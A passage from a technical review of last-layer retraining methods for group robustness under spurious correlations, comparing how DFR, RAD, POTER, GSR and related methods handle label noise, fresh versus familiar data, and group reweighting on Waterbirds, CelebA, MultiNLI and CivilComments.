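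The table gives WGA in percent as noise in the group labels increases. Downsampling here is DFR without the averaging over several subsets.

| Wrong group labels | CelebA, downsampling | CelebA, upweighting | CelebA, RAD | MultiNLI, downsampling | MultiNLI, upweighting | MultiNLI, RAD |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 86.1 | 86.1 | 83.5 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| 5% | 84.1 | 82.6 | 83.5 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
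| 10% | 83.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 78.8 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 68.5 |

On each dataset, with 5% label noise, RAD beats one of the two methods that rely on group labels and trails the other by less than two points. Stromberg and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their result when they conclude that RAD outperforms such methods at only 5% noise. RAD leads both from 10% onward, though on CelebA its lead over downsampling at 10% is within the variation between runs. Averaging over ten subsets, as DFR does, does not protect against label noise. In separate runs on CelebA, the averaged classifier scored 87.3% with correct labels, 83.8% at 5% noise and 79.2% at 10%.

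On Waterbirds and CivilComments, even 20% noise in the group labels had almost no effect. In the Waterbirds validation set, backgrounds are balanced within each class, and random labelling errors do not upset that balance. Wrong group labels therefore matter most when the held-out data are skewed, which is also when group labels are most useful.

All the methods in this comparison, including RAD, were tuned on the other half of the validation set, which had correct group labels. RAD's search covered about 2,000 combinations of settings. A practitioner with that many correct labels could fit DFR on them and ignore the noisy half. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that wrong labels do damage than that RAD is needed.

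### Errors in the class labels

Wrong group labels cannot affect the fit of methods that look for minority examples among a model's errors, but wrong class labels can. Images with wrong class labels end up among the errors and receive extra weight. Most of these images belong to majority groups, because most images do.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, correct the class labels before running RAD or SELF. They replace each label with the majority vote of the $k$ held-out examples whose embeddings are closest. Noisier labels require more neighbors. If 20% of labels are wrong and all the neighbors truly belong to the same class, the vote is wrong 5.8% of the time with five neighbors, but less than 0.1% of the time with 25.

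The vote works only if neighbors share the label being corrected. Stromberg and colleagues expect this for classes, because a trained network places examples of one class close together. They do not expect it for groups, so they advise against correcting group labels this way. Even for classes, the assumption is weakest for minority examples. A network that misclassifies a waterbird on land may well have placed it among landbirds, whose votes would replace its correct label with a wrong one. The method also assumes that the original network trained on clean labels.

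In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and put the noise in the training set itself. They compared their method, POTER, with AFR and with kNN-RAD, which combines nearest-neighbor voting and RAD. The table gives WGA in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% noise | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, 0% noise | CelebA, 10% | CelebA, 30% |
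|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| kNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

AFR loses 30 points on Waterbirds at 10% label noise. Voting among nearest neighbors prevents most of that loss, but not when the errors are concentrated in the minority groups. When 60% of the labels in those groups were wrong and all others were correct, kNN-RAD scored 7.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.3% for POTER. Most of a minority image's neighbors from its own group then have the wrong label, so voting spreads the errors.

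POTER doesn't look at errors at all. It compares the training images with a reference set of group-labeled validation images, using embeddings from a pretrained network. Within each class, it computes the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto the reference distribution, a problem known as optimal transport. The solution assigns each training example $i$ a number $f_i$, which indicates how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight. The weights are

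$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes them more unequal. A landbird on land with the wrong label "waterbird" is far from the reference waterbirds on land, so it receives little weight. POTER then trains the whole network on the weighted data and is therefore an alternative to last-layer retraining.

The method needs surprisingly few reference images. On Waterbirds, reducing the reference set from 599 images to about 60 lowered worst-group accuracy only from 90.9% to 89.8%. But Jo and colleagues kept all other settings unchanged in this test, and those settings had been chosen using many more group labels.

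The noise experiments also omit an obvious competitor, DFR run on the validation set. Jo and colleagues assume that this set has correct class and group labels, which is all DFR needs to refit the last layer of a network trained on noisy data. It is therefore unclear whether POTER's advantage comes from better weights or from its use of clean labels.

### Expectations for 10, 100 and 1,000 labels

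No experiment covers all three budgets under the same conditions, so the estimates below are inferences. They depend mainly on how many examples of the rarest group a practitioner finds by labelling. The table shows how many blond men a practitioner can expect to find in CelebA by labelling images at random or by labelling only images of blond people.

| Group labels | All images | Blond people only |
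|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 60 |

With only 10 group labels, fitting DFR is likely to make the classifier worse, as it did with five on Waterbirds. Class-balanced retraining is the safest choice because it needs no group labels. AFR or SELF may do better, but 10 labels are hardly enough to confirm it.

**100 labels** are probably still best used to choose settings for AFR or SELF. Even if all 100 came from blond people, they would include only about six men. An accuracy of 85% measured on six images has a standard error of about 15 points, which is precise enough to rule out very bad settings but not to rank good ones. If four groups are naturally balanced, 100 labels give 25 examples of each, and DFR becomes worth trying.

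With 1,000 labels, the better method depends on how the labels are collected. A random sample of CelebA would contain about nine blond men. In the ablation, refitting with 11 or 12 blond men gave 72.0%, which is below AFR's usual 82.0% and SELF's 83.9%. A practitioner could instead label about 900 blond people and 100 others, which would give a balanced set with about 53 images per group. The ablation score with 57 or 58 blond men was 85.7%, but that reweighting set was larger, so DFR would probably score about the same as SELF. On data as balanced as the Waterbirds validation set, 1,000 labels should bring DFR close to its full score of 92.9%.

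These estimates are for four groups. Qiu and colleagues note that more groups require more labels even for choosing settings, and 1,000 labels spread evenly over 16 groups would give each group only about 62.

If some group labels may be wrong, it makes sense to check the apparent members of the rarest group first. In the example with 5% noise, rechecking the 158 people labelled as blond men, about a tenth of the blond people in the held-out half, would remove all 72 women among them.

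## Whether the gain comes from fresh data or from better balance

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on examples that the network has not trained on, and it gives rare groups a larger share of those examples than they had in training. If the fresh examples alone produce the gain in worst-group accuracy, a practitioner only has to set some training data aside, but if balance alone produces it, the balanced set can be drawn from the original training data.

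### The "free lunch" experiment

LaBonte and colleagues split each training set at random, trained a network on 95% of it and refitted the last layer on the other 5%. Both parts had the same skew between groups, and both stages sampled the classes equally often. The baseline was class-balanced ERM on the whole training set. They tuned nothing, so the experiment used no group labels. The table gives WGA in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

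| Dataset | ERM on all the data | ERM on 95%, refit on 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 72.4 ± 3.5 |
| CelebA | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 74.1 ± 2.1 |
| CivilComments | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 80.7 ± 1.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 ± 2.4 | 64.4 ± 1.1 |

LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" because it needs no additional data or annotations, but they did not settle why it works. They put the largest gain at 17 points, although the gain on CivilComments in these figures is 20.5. Another table in the paper has slightly different scores for the refitted networks, including 77.9% on CivilComments and 77.4% on Waterbirds, so it is unclear whether the split helps on Waterbirds at all. Only about three waterbirds on land appear in 5% of that training set. On MultiNLI the split lowered WGA, perhaps because removing data from ERM training still hurt performance there. The gain is clear only on CelebA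 and CivilComments, the two datasets with the most unequal classes.

### Refitting on data the network has already seen

LaBonte and colleagues tested whether the 5% used to refit the last layer has to be fresh. They refit the layer on data the network had already trained on, again with balanced classes, and worst-group accuracy changed by less than two points on every dataset.

Kirichenko and colleagues made a similar comparison with balanced groups. One variant of DFR fits the new layer on a group-balanced subset of the training data. Another, described earlier, also keeps the minority groups out of the feature extractor's training, so they are new to the network at the refit. The table compares both variants' WGA, in percent, with that of standard DFR, which uses validation data.

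| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (ERM) | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Training data, minority groups new to the network | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

On CelebA, retraining the last layer on training data gives a worst-group accuracy 7.6 points lower than retraining it on validation data. A shortage of rare examples cannot explain this gap, because the training set has 1,387 blond men and the validation set only 182. It might explain the small gap on Waterbirds, where the training set has 56 waterbirds on land and the validation set has 133.

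The third row is the more telling result. Its feature extractor learned from strictly less data, yet WGA is more than eight points higher on CelebA and CivilComments than in the second row. The balance of the refitting data is the same in both rows, and the majority examples are familiar to the network in both. What hurts the refit is that the network has already trained on the minority examples. (Kirichenko and colleagues write that this variant wins on all four datasets, but on Waterbirds it is 0.3 points behind.)

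Independently, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, refitted the last layer with group DRO, using group labels from the training set. They compared a refit on the network's own training data with a refit on a separate 30% of the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
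| ERM | 69.8 | 44.4 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Refit on the same data | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Train on 70%, refit on the other 30% | 89.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 |

Fresh data add 10 to 21 points on three datasets and almost nothing on CivilComments. Fresh data help in both papers, but the gain on Waterbirds is 14 points here and 2.7 points with DFR. DFR's strong L1 penalty, averaging and subsampling probably limit the harm from reusing training examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues dropped these and instead sampled the groups equally often, they got only 76.5% on Waterbirds with the training data, compared with 89.2% with the validation data.

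The fresh dataset can be small if it includes enough rare examples. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, holding out 5% of CelebA, which included about 70 blond men, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. Holding out 10% of Waterbirds, which included only about six waterbirds on land, gave 83.5%.

### How familiar examples mislead the new layer

A network trained for long enough classifies its own training examples correctly whether or not it has learned anything general from them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on 70% of Waterbirds. It was 100% accurate in every group on those images, but on the remaining 30% it classified only 44.4% of the waterbirds on land correctly.

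This weakens any attempt to rebalance the training data by weighting. In logistic regression, an example with weight $\mu_i$, embedding $e_i$ and predicted probability $\hat p_i$ for the correct class pulls on the last layer's weights with a force of

$$\mu_i\,(1-\hat p_i)\,\lVert e_i\rVert.$$

Once the network has memorized the example, $\hat p_i$ is close to 1 and the product is close to zero, even if $\mu_i$ is large. Nguyen and colleagues make this argument for a refit that continues from the old last layer.

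DFR trains a new last layer, so the loss on its examples does not start near zero. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute DFR's difficulty with examples the network has already trained on to a shift in the embeddings. Memorizing a minority example changes its embedding, so the new layer learns from embeddings that differ from those of minority examples at test time. If the network has never trained on the minority group, the embeddings used for retraining have the same distribution as those at test time. Two-dimensional plots of the Waterbirds embeddings show the shift for minority examples the network trained on, but not for new ones.

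An extension of the earlier two-feature example shows how this can defeat perfect balance. Keep the core feature $z_c$ and the spurious feature $z_s$, and add a third entry that records what the network has memorized:

$$z_m = \begin{cases} y + \varepsilon_m & \text{for minority examples from the training set,}\\ \varepsilon_m & \text{for all other examples,}\end{cases} \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim N(0,\,0.09).$$

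In the training set, apart from noise, $z_m = (y-a)/2$, so $z_s + 2z_m = y$. The spurious feature $z_s$ doesn't predict the label by itself on group-balanced data, but together with the memory $z_m$ it gives the label almost exactly. Fitting the linear discriminant on balanced training data gives weights of 1 on $z_c$, 2.07 on $z_s$ and 4.52 on $z_m$.

This classifier gets 97% of the minority examples seen in training right. On new minority examples, the memory entry contains only noise, but the weight on the spurious feature is unchanged. The average score for $y=1$ and $a=-1$ is $1-2.07=-1.07$, with a standard deviation of 1.80, so accuracy is 28%. A balanced refit on fresh data would have given 84%.

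Real networks fit this account only in part. On CelebA, Nguyen and colleagues' network correctly classified 46.3% of the blond men in its training data and 35.5% of new ones, so it had memorized relatively few of them. Yet in their comparison, refitting on training data reduced performance most on CelebA. On Waterbirds, where the shift in the embeddings is clearly visible, it barely reduced DFR's performance.

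### A hypothesis about collapse and margins

Hill and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the "free lunch" experiment, tried to explain why an equally skewed held-out set should help. Their first explanation drew on neural collapse, the tendency late in training for the embeddings of all training examples in a class to converge on the class mean. Since majority groups dominate the class means, the original last layer would be biased toward them. The embeddings of held-out examples do not collapse this way, so a last layer refit on them could still learn from the differences between groups.

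If a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the unpenalized logistic loss gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Earlier theory had shown that, under certain conditions, this classifier also has the best possible worst-group accuracy (WGA).

To look for collapse, Hill and colleagues measured

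$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\,\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the embeddings around their class means, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse. The measure is zero when every embedding equals its class mean. Storing the two matrices for ResNet-50 would take 150 GiB. They avoided this with a standard estimate of the trace, which averages $z^\top M z$ over a few random vectors $z$ for $M=\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^\dagger$ and needs only about 2 MiB.

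$\mathcal{NC}_1$ fell in the first few passes over the data and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual training, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

This test is less conclusive than it appears because it seems to measure the feature maps before pooling. Its vectors have 100,352 entries for ResNet-50, which is 2,048 features at each of 49 image locations. The last layer receives only the average of each feature over those locations, and these 2,048 averages could collapse even if the maps do not.

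Hill and colleagues rejected their margin hypothesis on evidence that does not have this problem. The refitted layer was still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. Theory predicts this slow convergence, since the bound on the error after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $\log\log t/\log t$, which falls by only 12% between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds, around zero on CivilComments and no higher than 0.53 on the other two datasets.

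### Varying the balance of both stages

Hill and colleagues' second explanation is that refitting helps when the held-out set has a better group balance than the training set. To test it, they varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority group divided by the size of the majority group within each class. They discarded examples to set the ratio in each stage to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, while keeping the classes equal and the amount of data per stage constant. The ERM baseline also trained on the held-out examples, so refitting had no advantage in the amount of data.

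Refitting the last layer gave a substantial gain only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and it hurt performance when the ratio was lower. At equal ratios, a network with a refitted last layer did about as well as one trained on all the data. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Hill and colleagues report the correlation between the WGA of ERM and that of the refitted networks across group ratios. It averages 0.93 on Waterbirds, above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where it ranges from 0.35 to 0.93. These correlations are weaker evidence than the direct comparison at equal ratios, because two curves can rise together even if one is always five points higher. A high correlation therefore would not rule out a constant gain from fresh data.

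Hill and colleagues also did not test refitting on data the model had already seen, because they varied the balance and used held-out examples for every refit. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who kept the balance fixed and varied whether the data were fresh.

### The weak baseline behind the free lunch

Both stages of the "free lunch" had the same class balance, so its gain still needs an explanation. Hill and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a weak baseline. They tried every combination of four treatments in the two stages: no class balancing, discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving the smaller class more weight in the loss.

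Without class balancing in either stage, refitting lowered WGA or left it within one standard deviation of ERM on all four datasets. With class balancing, ERM's WGA depended heavily on the balancing method. On CelebA and CivilComments, WGA deteriorated during training when the smaller class was sampled more often or weighted more heavily, but not when examples from the larger class were discarded. A class-balanced refit brought even the poor CelebA networks back to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM. The "free lunch" baseline was trained by sampling the smaller class more often, so refitting had a lot of room to improve on it.

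LaBonte and colleagues list results from earlier work that support this reading. ERM with reweighted classes and early stopping reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on CivilComments and 76.8% on CelebA, close to the split's 80.7% and 74.1%. Unlike the split, however, this method needed group labels to determine when to stop training.

Zhang's (2025) master's thesis, *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, also finds that frequent sampling and heavier weights often cause WGA to collapse. It reaches the same conclusion about group balance, but it isn't independent confirmation because Zhang co-wrote the paper by Hill and colleagues.

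Hill and colleagues extend the argument to class-balanced retraining and AFR, which they regard as hidden forms of group balancing. Class-balanced retraining scores high on Waterbirds because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. When they refitted on 20% of the Waterbirds training set instead, the advantage disappeared. For AFR, Qiu and colleagues found that any positive $\gamma$ gave weights that made the Waterbirds groups more balanced. The argument about AFR relies on these weights rather than new experiments, but AFR does have a weak result on CelebA, as the explanation predicts.

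### Fresh data and balance in combination

The weak baseline cannot be the whole explanation. Hill and colleagues suggest that a refit escapes the deterioration because it trains only a linear layer on fixed features. But LaBonte and colleagues refit only a linear layer on both familiar and held-out data, with the same class balancing and from the same weak baseline, and the refit on familiar data recovered nothing. It reached 66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments, while the refit on held-out data reached 73.0% and 77.9%.

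A likely reason is that balancing has little effect on examples the network has memorized. The two stages of the "free lunch" were nominally equally balanced, but the large network could fit the rare examples individually, and their extra weight then had little effect. The refit applied the same weighting to examples the network still got wrong. This would also explain why discarding examples and weighting them, which give the same nominal balance, produced such different ERM networks.

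The next table separates the two effects as far as published results allow. It gives the change in WGA, in points, from an ERM baseline in the same paper. The first row comes from LaBonte and colleagues, whose baseline was also trained on the held-out data, and the other two come from Kirichenko and colleagues. Waterbirds is omitted because its validation set has a different group balance from its training set.

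| Data for the new last layer | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fresh, original balance | +0.9 | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Familiar, group-balanced | +33.8 | +5.6 | +2.4 |
| Fresh, group-balanced | +41.4 | +8.8 | +14.5 |

Fresh data alone bring no gain on any of the three datasets. Balance alone brings most of the gain on CelebA and MultiNLI but very little on CivilComments, where only the two together work. The CivilComments figures should be read with some caution, because the first row is based on four groups and the others on 16, and because Nguyen and colleagues found hardly any benefit from fresh data on that dataset. The evidence is more consistent for CelebA, where balance has the larger effect and fresh data increase it.

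Training the feature extractor on minority examples makes them less useful for the last layer, which matters when there are few of them. The extractor may learn nearly as well without them. The variant that kept them out of the first stage matched standard DFR on CelebA without fitting anything on the validation set, but it requires group labels for the training data, which standard DFR does not.

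### Results that balance does not explain

Hill and colleagues report three combinations of balancing methods, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, in which the refitted network beat every ERM network by at least one standard deviation. They suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter. The results could also be due to chance, since they compared 64 combinations with three runs each.

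They also infer that DFR is probably the upper limit for any last-layer method without group labels. But in one result from the earlier paper by LaBonte and colleagues, the early-stop misclassification variant of SELF scored 2.5 points higher than DFR on MultiNLI in the same codebase, although it used group labels to choose its settings.

The compositions of the SELF sets fit the balance explanation on CivilComments but not on CelebA. On CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity made up 51% of the set of misclassified examples and 24% of the set chosen by early-stop disagreement. The second set is close to the balanced share of 25%, and retraining on it gave a WGA 16 points higher. On CelebA, the same two kinds of set did equally well despite very different shares of blond men.

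Random selection also beat class-balanced retraining on CelebA, although a random set of 500 images contains only about five blond men, the same proportion as in the held-out data. Group balance cannot explain that result, but the tuning and starting weights discussed earlier might. LaBonte and colleagues propose a more direct test that gives two selection rules the same group balance and checks whether one still does better.

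## Whether equal group shares are the best target

DFR discards held-out examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Giving rare groups more weight in the loss would balance the groups and keep every example. Equal weight may also not be the best target, because worst-group accuracy depends on both how common each group is and how hard it is to classify.

### Discarding and weighting in the linear problem

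Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the held-out data and each of its examples has weight $c_g$. Refitting the last layer then minimizes

$$\sum_g \pi_g\, c_g\, L_g(w, b),$$

where $L_g$ is the expected loss within group $g$. Without balancing, $c_g = 1$ and the large groups dominate. Downsampling keeps $c_g = 1$ but changes every share to $1/G$, where $G$ is the number of groups. Upweighting keeps the original shares and sets $c_g = 1/(G\pi_g)$. On the CelebA validation set, this gives each blond man a weight of 27.3 and each non-blond woman a weight of 0.58.

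Downsampling and upweighting both give each of the $G$ groups the same total weight, $\pi_g c_g = 1/G$. Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2024) conclude in *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* that the two methods have the same expected loss and therefore the same best classifier. This holds for any loss function, any distribution of the embeddings and any number of groups, even with an L1 penalty like DFR's.

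### Worst-group error with Gaussian embeddings

To calculate the error itself, Welfert and colleagues assume that each group's embeddings follow a normal distribution with its own mean and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The two classes are equally common, and each of the two minority groups has a share $\pi_0 \le \tfrac14$. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the class means when the spurious attribute is the same, and $\Delta_s$ the difference between the attribute means when the class is the same. Their lengths in units of the noise are

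$$d_c = \sqrt{\Delta_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_c}, \qquad d_s = \sqrt{\Delta_s^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta_s}.$$

If $\Delta_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_s = 0$, a classifier fitted by squared error has the worst-group error

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\,d_s^2 - d_c^2}{2\sqrt{d_c^2 + k^2 d_s^2}}\right), \qquad k = \frac{1-4\pi_0}{1 + 2\pi_0(1-2\pi_0)\,d_s^2}.$$

The number $k$ measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious feature. It is zero at equal shares, where the error is $\Phi(-d_c/2)$ and does not depend on the spurious feature. The earlier two-feature example has $d_c = 2$ and $d_s = 6.67$, and the formula reproduces its WGA of 5.6% before balancing and 84.1% after. Welfert and colleagues prove that the error falls steadily as $\pi_0$ rises to one quarter.

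Equal shares are exactly right here only because $\Delta_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_s = 0$. Without this condition, the same model gives equal errors in all four groups when each minority group has the share

$$\pi_0 = \frac14\left(1 + \frac{\Delta_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_s}{d_s^2}\right),$$

with $\Delta_s$ pointing toward the attribute value that usually accompanies the class $y=1$. Suppose the noise in the two features of the earlier example has a correlation of 0.5. On group-balanced data, the best linear fit then gives the spurious feature a small negative weight, because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the core feature. Accuracy is 87.7% in the minority groups but only 81.0% in the majority groups. If the minority groups together make up 42.5% of the data instead of 50%, the spurious weight is zero and every group reaches 84.1%. Equal shares therefore cost three points of WGA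 in this case, even with unlimited data.

### Why discarding seemed essential

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that subsampling is essential. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which is about expected losses, because the two methods can produce quite different classifiers with finite data.

Judged only by how much data each method uses, weighting is better than downsampling. Welfert and colleagues derive bounds on the squared error of the fitted weights that are proportional to $p/n$ for upweighting and $p/n_{\min}$ for downsampling, where $p$ is the number of features, $n$ the number of examples and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smallest group. On CelebA, the second ratio is 109 times the first. The bounds exaggerate the difference, since both methods converged at similar rates in simulations and downsampling did worse only on very small samples. By the effective sample size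 defined earlier, CelebA's validation set with equal group weights is worth about 2,630 equally weighted images, which is still 3.6 times the 728 in a subsample.

Weighting fails when the last layer can fit every example perfectly, which is usually possible when features outnumber examples. With squared error, a perfect fit has zero loss on every example, so increasing an example's weight changes nothing. With an unpenalized logistic loss, the fit approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary does not depend on the weights. Discarding examples changes the result because it removes some of the points that determine the boundary.

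CelebA's validation set has more images than the embedding has features, but the last layer may still memorize most of the few blond men, and once it has, giving them extra weight has little effect. A strong penalty should prevent this. Welfert and colleagues tested the methods using logistic regression with a strong L1 penalty on the validation data. They also tried mixup, which trains on random weighted averages of two embeddings from the same class but with different values of the spurious attribute. The table shows WGA in percent, converted from the errors in their paper, with standard deviations over ten runs. Colored MNIST here has two classes, the digits 0–4 and 5–9.

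| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No balancing | 90.9 | 43.3 | 85.5 |
| Downsampling | 93.0 ± 0.4 | 80.7 ± 3.1 | 90.1 ± 0.8 |
| Upweighting | 94.6 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Mixup | 93.8 ± 0.4 | 77.1 ± 1.5 | 90.0 ± 0.7 |

Downsampling does 2.4 points better than upweighting on CelebA, a gap smaller than downsampling's standard deviation, and 1.6 points worse on Colored MNIST. Upweighting has no standard deviation because it involves no random draws. The two methods also performed about equally well in the earlier label-noise experiments when the group labels were correct.

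Discarding data has no consistent advantage when the penalty is the same, but it is safer when the penalty is weak or absent. DFR also recovers some of the discarded data by averaging over subsamples.

### Weights beyond inverse frequency

Upweighting normally uses weights inversely proportional to group size. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) show that these weights are too small when the number of features is a sizable fraction of the number of examples. They analyze two classes, not groups. Each embedding is its class mean, $\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the fit uses squared error.

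Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the rare class, $\pi_-$ the share of the common class, and $\delta = d/n$ the number of features per example. The two classes have equal error when the weight of a rare example, relative to a common one, is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight and the second is a correction. In terms of the class counts $n_+$ and $n_-$, the formula simplifies to

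$$\rho = \frac{n_- - d/2}{n_+ - d/2}.$$

The best weight $\rho$ is the inverse-frequency weight computed after subtracting half the number of features from each class count. The subtraction removes a larger fraction of the rare class's count, so that class gets more weight than under plain inverse-frequency weighting. A flexible layer can fit much of the noise in a few rare examples, which reduces their training loss and so their influence on the fit. The extra weight compensates for this. Stromberg and colleagues prove that this $\rho$ minimizes the worst-class error if raising the weight always lowers the rare class's error and raises the common class's error.

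One of the paper's cases corresponds to 1,000 examples with 200 features, where 200 examples belong to the rare class and $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$. Inverse-frequency weighting gives each rare-class example 4 times the weight of a common-class example, but the paper's formula gives it $(800-100)/(200-100) = 7$ times the weight. This raises the rare class's share of the total weight from half to 64%. The errors below follow from the paper's equations.

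| Method | Weight of a rare example | Error, rare class | Error, common class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No balancing | 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Downsampling | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Inverse frequency | 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weight | 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The best weight lowers the worst-class error by only about 0.1 points compared with inverse frequency here, although Stromberg and colleagues describe it as strongly outperforming inverse frequency. Whether to weight or discard examples matters far more. Downsampling leaves 400 examples for 200 features, and the resulting noise raises the common class's error to 9.1% while hardly helping the rare class.

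The correction becomes large when the rare class has only slightly more than $d/2$ examples. With $d/2$ or fewer, no finite weight makes the two errors equal, and in this model it is best to increase the weight without limit. If the classes are very far apart, the unweighted fit can have the lower worst-class error, although both errors are tiny.

Applying the formula to a real network requires deciding what counts as a feature. Stromberg and colleagues found that three principal components captured 99% of the variance in their CelebA embeddings, so they set $d = 3$. Their task was to recognize straight hair, which 21% of the images show. With 20 images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight produced a much lower worst-class error. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost identical, and neither performed best. They acknowledge that counting features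 this way is a heuristic. If $d$ is this small, the correction matters only for very small reweighting sets.

### Learning a weight for each example

A group-labelled set can also serve to learn the weights of other data. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, hold out part of the training set, for example 10%, and train the network on the rest. They split the validation set into a target set, which guides the weights, and a selection set, which determines when to stop. Group-robust sample reweighting (GSR) then repeats four steps:

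1. Fit the last layer on the held-out training examples with their current weights, which start out equal, and an L2 penalty.
2. Measure the loss of each group in the target set, and put more emphasis on groups with a high loss.
3. Estimate how a small increase in each held-out example's weight would change the emphasized target losses.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would lower those losses and reduce the others, with zero as the minimum.

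Step 3 would be slow if it required a new fit for every example. An influence function estimates the change from the current fit alone. Let $\theta$ be the fitted parameters of the last layer, $\ell_i$ the loss on held-out example $i$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. At the minimum, the gradient of that loss is zero. Raising the weight $w_i$ adds a little of $\nabla\ell_i$ to the gradient, so the parameters must shift to bring it back to zero:

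$$\frac{d\theta}{dw_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{dL_g}{dw_i} = -\nabla L_g^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i,$$

where $L_g$ is the loss of group $g$ in the target set. A negative value means that the example helps that group. Inverting $H$ would be impractical for a whole network, but with two classes and ResNet-50 embeddings it has only about 2,000 rows. The L2 penalty guarantees that the inverse exists.

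The table compares WGA in percent, with 16 overlapping groups on CivilComments. The DFR scores are those from 2022.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| GSR without $H^{-1}$ | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

GSR ties with DFR on Waterbirds and trails it by 1.3 points on CelebA. Its average is higher than DFR's because of the two text datasets, especially MultiNLI, where it beats DFR by 3.8 points and slightly exceeds group DRO's 77.7%. Leaving out the inverse matrix lowers worst-group accuracy on every dataset, including by 5.4 points on Waterbirds.

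In the best models, the groups' total weights were unequal, and weights also varied widely within each group. Qiao and colleagues infer that the best models do not necessarily need equally weighted groups. The results are compatible with that inference but do not isolate the effect of unequal totals, because no version of GSR kept the totals equal while learning the weights within groups. GSR also has more data to fit than DFR. On MultiNLI, it has about 20,600 sentence pairs, a tenth of the training set, while a DFR subsample has 3,678. Some of the gain could come from the extra examples, or from small changes Qiao and colleagues made to the first training stage on the text datasets.

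Weighting individual examples can also limit the harm from wrong labels, which setting group totals cannot do. The five Waterbirds images with the highest weights all showed minority combinations of bird and background, though one had a wrong or ambiguous background label. That label did no harm because GSR never uses the group labels of the held-out images. Flipping up to 40% of the held-out class labels also reduced WGA only slightly, because GSR gave most mislabelled minority images a weight near zero. This protection depends on a target set with correct labels.

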